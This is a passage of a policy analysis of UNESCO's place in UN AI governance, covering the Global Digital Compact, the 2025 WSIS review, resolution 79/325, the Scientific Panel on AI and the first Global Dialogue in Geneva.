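UNESCO also got the coordination it had asked for, but in a form that moved some of the work away from it. In October 2024 Andersen told the HLCP that implementing the Compact was outside the committee's remit and had begun under the Secretary-General's leadership. UNESCO jointly led the HLCP's AI group, but this gave it no corresponding role in implementing the Compact. Eight months after the Compact's adoption, South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025), a policy brief from an organisation of developing countries, still found "considerable confusion" about how it fitted with existing UN initiatives.

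### Would the Compact absorb WSIS?

Much of that confusion concerned WSIS, which has themes called action lines, each assigned to one or more UN bodies. UNESCO is responsible for the line on the ethics of the information society, and for others on access to knowledge, cultural diversity and the media. WSIS therefore gives UNESCO a named role in digital ethics, which the Compact did not.

In the April 2024 draft, governments looked to a 2025 review of WSIS to adapt the action lines to the Compact. WSIS would have kept its structure but taken its priorities from the Compact. The agencies started from WSIS instead. ITU's *WSIS Process follow-up on the Summit of the Future Outcome Documents* (2025), a paper for a working group of its council, refers to a matrix that the UN Group on the Information Society had compiled to match the Compact with WSIS. UNESCO, the ITU and other bodies coordinate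 their WSIS work through this group. An agency can use such a matrix to argue that its WSIS programmes already carry out parts of the Compact.

In June 2025 the Internet Governance Project, a university research group in the United States, reported that long-time observers had told it ODET regarded WSIS as competition, though ODET did not say this openly. Agencies in Geneva and Paris feared losing "control" of digital policy to New York. The ITU and UNESCO had drawn closer together and lobbied member states to insist on combining the two processes. Governments had their own reason to agree, since few wanted to attend both. Like Lynch's account a year earlier, this one relies on unnamed insiders, but the two agree on who was worried and why.

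If WSIS merged into the Compact, ODET would be well placed to run the follow-up, whereas the reverse would pass the Compact's goals to the agencies in charge of the WSIS action lines. The Internet Governance Project thought it more likely that both processes would continue side by side with little integration.

The General Assembly finished its WSIS review in December 2025 and kept WSIS and the Compact separate. It retained the WSIS action lines, made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, and asked the UN Group on the Information Society to prepare a joint road map for WSIS and the Compact. This outcome was better for UNESCO than the April 2024 draft had indicated, because UNESCO kept its responsibility for digital ethics under WSIS and the agencies' own group was to work out how the Compact would fit in.

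## What part does UNESCO have in the UN's scientific panel and dialogue on AI?

UNESCO helps to organise the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), but it does not decide what either concludes. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. UNESCO and the ITU coordinated the secretariat for the first Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026. ODET, the Secretary-General's technology office, coordinates the Panel's secretariat and is taking over coordination of the Dialogue's secretariat for 2027. UNESCO belongs to both secretariats.

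### What governments agreed in resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly set the terms for the Panel and the Dialogue by consensus on 26 August 2025, in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually known as resolution 79/325. The Panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Every year they must review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning it should help governments decide without telling them what to do. They can also write shorter briefs on particular subjects.

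The Secretary-General holds an open call for candidates and recommends 40 to the General Assembly, which appoints them. He must balance regions, sexes and levels of technological development, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied. The Assembly appointed 19 women and 21 men in February 2026.

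Employees of the UN system cannot serve on the scientific panel, so UNESCO's specialists in AI ethics are ineligible. The resolution also gives UNESCO no part in choosing the panel's members.

The Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and campaigners. It lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. The President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The Co-Chairs choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards.

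Three of the Dialogue's seven themes are close to UNESCO's work. One covers the "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications" of AI, another covers human rights, and the third covers transparency, accountability and human oversight. The other four are safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in countries' capacity, the compatibility of different countries' rules, and open software, data and models.

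Governments limited the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI. UNESCO's Recommendation opposes handing life-and-death decisions to machines, but the Dialogue cannot discuss how that principle applies to autonomous weapons. In his opening speech in Geneva, Guterres acknowledged that the Dialogue was about civilian AI but still called for a ban on such weapons.

### How the Working Group got into the text

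UNESCO's role comes from paragraph 10 of the resolution, in which governments ask the Secretary-General to arrange secretariat support "within existing resources and mandates". They ask him to draw on capacities across the UN system, including those of the Working Group that UNESCO and the ITU lead. The resolution does not name UNESCO, and it mentions the ITU only as the organiser of AI for Good, the summit alongside which the first Dialogue was to meet.

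Negotiators added the reference to the Working Group late, in the third revision of 24 June 2025, and kept it from then on. In February, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) had proposed a secretariat within the UN, working "in coordination with UN agencies". Negotiators had reached a second revision by 17 June, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). That version of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* provided for support from "UN system-wide capacities" but named no group.

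The third revision, which gave the agencies a supporting role, also introduced the bar on UN employees serving on the Panel. It added a paragraph under which the Panel and the Dialogue "shall contribute" to AI training and other capacity-building with the specialised agencies. In the fourth revision, of 17 July, negotiators weakened this to encouraging the agencies to consider the two bodies' contributions.

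Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, offers an explanation for both changes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He writes that governments did not want to give the secretariat to ODET and turned to the Working Group for its broader expertise. But they did not trust the agencies very far either, he writes, because UN bodies compete for shrinking donations and some lobby governments for wording that strengthens their own mandates. Governments therefore wanted the UN to give the Panel administrative and logistical help but stay out of its reports and working methods.

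Oweke now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, and his account is that of a negotiator for one side. The drafts are consistent with it but do not record anyone's motives. If he is right, the Working Group was included in paragraph 10 more because of doubts about ODET than because of confidence in UNESCO.

### Who runs the two secretariats

ODET still obtained the leading role in the Panel's secretariat. Paragraph 10 left the arrangements to the Secretary-General, and Gill and his office coordinate the secretariat, which includes members from UNESCO and the ITU. It handles logistics and administration and gives other help when the Panel asks. According to the United Nations, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and no part of the UN reviews or approves the findings.

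UNESCO, the ITU, ODET and the Executive Office of the Secretary-General form the Dialogue's joint secretariat. ITU's *July in Geneva brings critical global AI conversations* calls UNESCO and the ITU the "coordinating entities" for the first session. The preparations took eight months and included regional, thematic and online consultations. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue reports 1,532 written submissions. According to the American University of Paris' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, UNESCO hosted a consultation at its Paris headquarters on 17 April 2026, and two of the university's professors contributed.

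The UN set aside no new money from its regular budget for this work (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Travel support for participants from developing countries came from the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry, and the joint secretariat selected the recipients.

A coordinator can do a lot to shape a meeting by proposing speakers, drafting questions and sorting submissions. But if UNESCO wanted a session on AI and endangered languages, it could only suggest the idea to the Co-Chairs and find speakers, because the Co-Chairs choose the main topics. UNESCO also could not get governments to adopt a text at the end, because the Dialogue does not negotiate one.

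### The Panel's preliminary report

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. According to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026), the Panel found that two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the world's leading AI systems and warned that the chance to write common rules may not last.

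*Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), a commentary from the British think tank Chatham House, notes that the Panel counted over 40 types of AI governance instrument and described governance as largely voluntary and concentrated in companies. The finding about voluntary governance also applies to UNESCO, whose Recommendation is voluntary.

When Ressa presented the report in Geneva, her first example was about language. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had turned smallpox into syphilis and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. UNESCO has long treated linguistic diversity as a cultural matter, but errors like these are a medical problem for patients. Such evidence gives UNESCO a stronger case with health and technology ministers than an appeal to heritage would.

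One of the Panel's seven working groups deals with human rights, information and democracy, and another with "cultural and individual flourishing", so the Panel's scientific work covers UNESCO's subjects, although UNESCO staff have no part in it. Bengio told the Dialogue that the report makes no specific policy recommendations and leaves those to the participants.

### What El-Enany said in Geneva

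The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. El-Enany spoke fourth at the opening, after Guterres, the President of the General Assembly and Bogdan-Martin, and before Gill.

In his speech, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, he said that a gap remained between governments' ambitions for AI and what they had put into practice, and that UNESCO had "a distinctive role to play" in closing it. He offered the Recommendation as a common foundation. He said that UNESCO was working with more than 80 countries on laws, institutions and skills, and that more than 50,000 civil servants and judicial staff had used its training and tools. These figures indicate how widely UNESCO works, but they don't measure whether ministries now buy or use AI differently.

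El-Enany announced that UNESCO was starting to consider a new global standard to protect children and young people in the age of AI. Member states would have to adopt any such standard, and he gave no date. That same morning, Guterres called for an AI Child Safety Pledge. He wanted companies to test any system that children can reach, to stop their AI from generating sexual images of children, and to connect a child in distress with human help.

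The two proposals could complement each other. Companies can sign a pledge within months, while a UNESCO standard would take years and would address governments, which can pass laws. But UNESCO will start its work after the Secretary-General has set out three rules, and the ITU has been preparing a joint statement on the same subject. El-Enany called for a "one UN approach".

In an ITU press release the same day, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), he said that AI should strengthen the diversity of cultures and languages and not erode it.

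### Ethics, culture and human rights in the programme

The organisers grouped the seven themes into four sessions: opportunities and implications, AI divides, safety, and human rights. Members of the Working Group prepared at least the first two. The programme in Internet Society's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, published before the event, lists the UN's environment and industrial development bodies as facilitators of the first session, which covered ethics, culture and language, and the UN's development and disaster-risk bodies as facilitators of the second. It lists none for the sessions on safety and human rights, so UNESCO may have helped with either.

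Oddly, UNESCO did not facilitate the session closest to its mandate. The programme also scheduled Bogdan-Martin for that session's opening conversation, with Estonia's president, and El-Enany for the one on AI divides, with El Salvador's vice-president. This may be because the coordinators shared out the sessions to give other agencies something to do. UNESCO spent its time on capacity, the subject governments care about most. In the written submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. Ethical, cultural and linguistic questions also ranked high, but not at the top.

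Speakers raised UNESCO's concerns without its help. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* quotes Yossi Matias, the head of Google Research, on the need to understand "cultural nuances" if AI is to serve each community. In the human rights session, panellists asked for concrete obligations, red lines and clear accountability for harm. The same article says that the ITU "coordinated preparations" for the Dialogue and leaves UNESCO out, although Bogdan-Martin had credited UNESCO from the podium. The omission is minor, but credit matters to agencies that compete for donors.

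The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the Co-Chairs' summary of four areas of "emerging convergence". The first is the promise of AI, though the Co-Chairs also mention its ethical, cultural and linguistic implications, among others. The second is the divide in computing power, data and skills. The third is human rights, particularly the protection of children, which "must be considered" throughout the life of an AI system. The fourth is international cooperation, with the UN as a convening platform.

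Two of the four points therefore cover UNESCO's subjects, but none mentions UNESCO or its Recommendation. The wording is also mild, since a government can consider human rights and still buy a surveillance system. The Co-Chairs wrote the summary as their own observations, and it does not commit any government.

### Who should take the Dialogue forward?

Chatham House would have ODET lead the "Dialogue of Dialogues", the name of a closing plenary in Geneva and, more broadly, of the idea that the UN should connect existing AI initiatives without replacing them. It argues that ODET oversees the Compact and is best placed to coordinate across the UN and to balance governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. It would keep the Dialogue alongside AI for Good and the WSIS Forum, which saves money and brings an audience, but with safeguards under ODET against undue corporate influence. UNESCO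 is not part of its argument.

The concern about companies is reasonable, since AI for Good is partly a trade event. But the claim that ODET is best placed rests on its mandate rather than on experience of running the Dialogue, since UNESCO and the ITU coordinated the only one held so far. The claim also conflicts with the reluctance that Oweke describes. If governments turned to the Working Group because they did not want ODET in charge, giving ODET the lead could reduce their trust in the Dialogue. His article does not support UNESCO or the ITU as an alternative either, since he regards support from a "fragmented" UN system as one of the Panel's handicaps.

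Writing six months before the Dialogue, Camelli and de Mooij of New York University's Center on International Cooperation were more concerned with what it should produce. They wanted a light secretariat and a Global AI Governance Roadmap that governments would negotiate over two years. They thought the Dialogue "cannot and should not" replace bodies such as UNESCO, the ITU or ODET, but should identify where each is best placed to lead. They suggested that the Secretary-General write a paper mapping the existing bodies and setting out options, including a council on AI governance.

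Another part of their plan, a declaration on AI and information integrity, would affect UNESCO more. It would cover matters such as labels for AI-made content and rules for platforms during elections, and it would turn existing guidance, including UNESCO's, into enforceable expectations negotiated between governments. This would give UNESCO's ideas more force, but the text would belong to the General Assembly, and diplomats in New York would interpret and revise it. Nothing so ambitious is in sight. Resolution 79/325 provides for summaries and consultations, and governments negotiated nothing at the Dialogue in Geneva.

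Human rights campaigners judge the process by whether it is based on rights. In June 2025 Global Partners Digital had "serious concerns" that the two bodies would fall short of a rights-based approach, even though the second revision already listed human rights among the themes. CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue* reports that the Coalition, a group of governments that promotes rights online, asked for a process grounded in international human rights law. After the event, five civil society coalitions again called for "rights-based" governance in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026).

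The reference to law matters because human rights treaties bind the states that have ratified them, while UNESCO's Recommendation is not binding. Access Now (2025), a digital rights group, had asked the Panel to use the work of the UN human rights office as well as UNESCO's and the ITU's. That office has no seat in the joint secretariat, so UNESCO is the member with the most to contribute on rights.

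### Dates that could change UNESCO's part

The United States is due to leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026. The State Department announced the withdrawal in July 2025, objecting to what it called divisive social and cultural causes and to UNESCO's admission of Palestine. Audrey Azoulay, then Director-General, put the US contribution at about 8% of UNESCO's total budget. UNESCO can absorb a loss of that size, but paragraph 10 provides no new money for secretariat work, so UNESCO will have to pay the staff it assigns to the Panel and the Dialogue from a smaller budget. The United States remains in the General Assembly, where it can argue over the future of both bodies.

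A new Secretary-General takes over from Guterres on 1 January 2027. He or she will control ODET and the Executive Office, two of the four members of the joint secretariat, and will decide how to apply paragraph 10. Chatham House points out that a new Secretary-General cannot abolish the Dialogue, because the General Assembly created it, but could give it low priority. A Secretary-General with little interest in AI might leave more of the work to UNESCO and the ITU, while one who wanted to save money might cut the support altogether.

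On **3 and 4 May 2027**, the second Dialogue will meet in New York, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. Gill told the Geneva meeting that his office, ODET, was preparing to take over the coordination. The change follows the Dialogue's move from Geneva, where the ITU is based, to New York, where ODET is based. The agencies might coordinate again when the Dialogue returns to Geneva, but the resolution does not guarantee this. The Co-Chairs will be Mutryce Agatha Williams and Jihoon Cha, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

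Unlike their predecessors, Williams and Cha must consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The third revision had foreseen a resolution on AI governance, and the fourth a negotiated declaration. The common understandings are weaker than either, but they will be the first text from the process that governments have to agree on. UNESCO has an interest in seeing its Recommendation mentioned there, and it will have to make its case without being the coordinator.

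Governments will review the Compact at the General Assembly's eighty-second session, which begins in September 2027, using the common understandings as one input. Under paragraph 12 of the resolution, they may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. They could then name a permanent secretariat, write UNESCO and the ITU into the text, or leave the matter to the Secretary-General again. The Panel's members, appointed for three years in February 2026, will be about halfway through their terms when the session opens.
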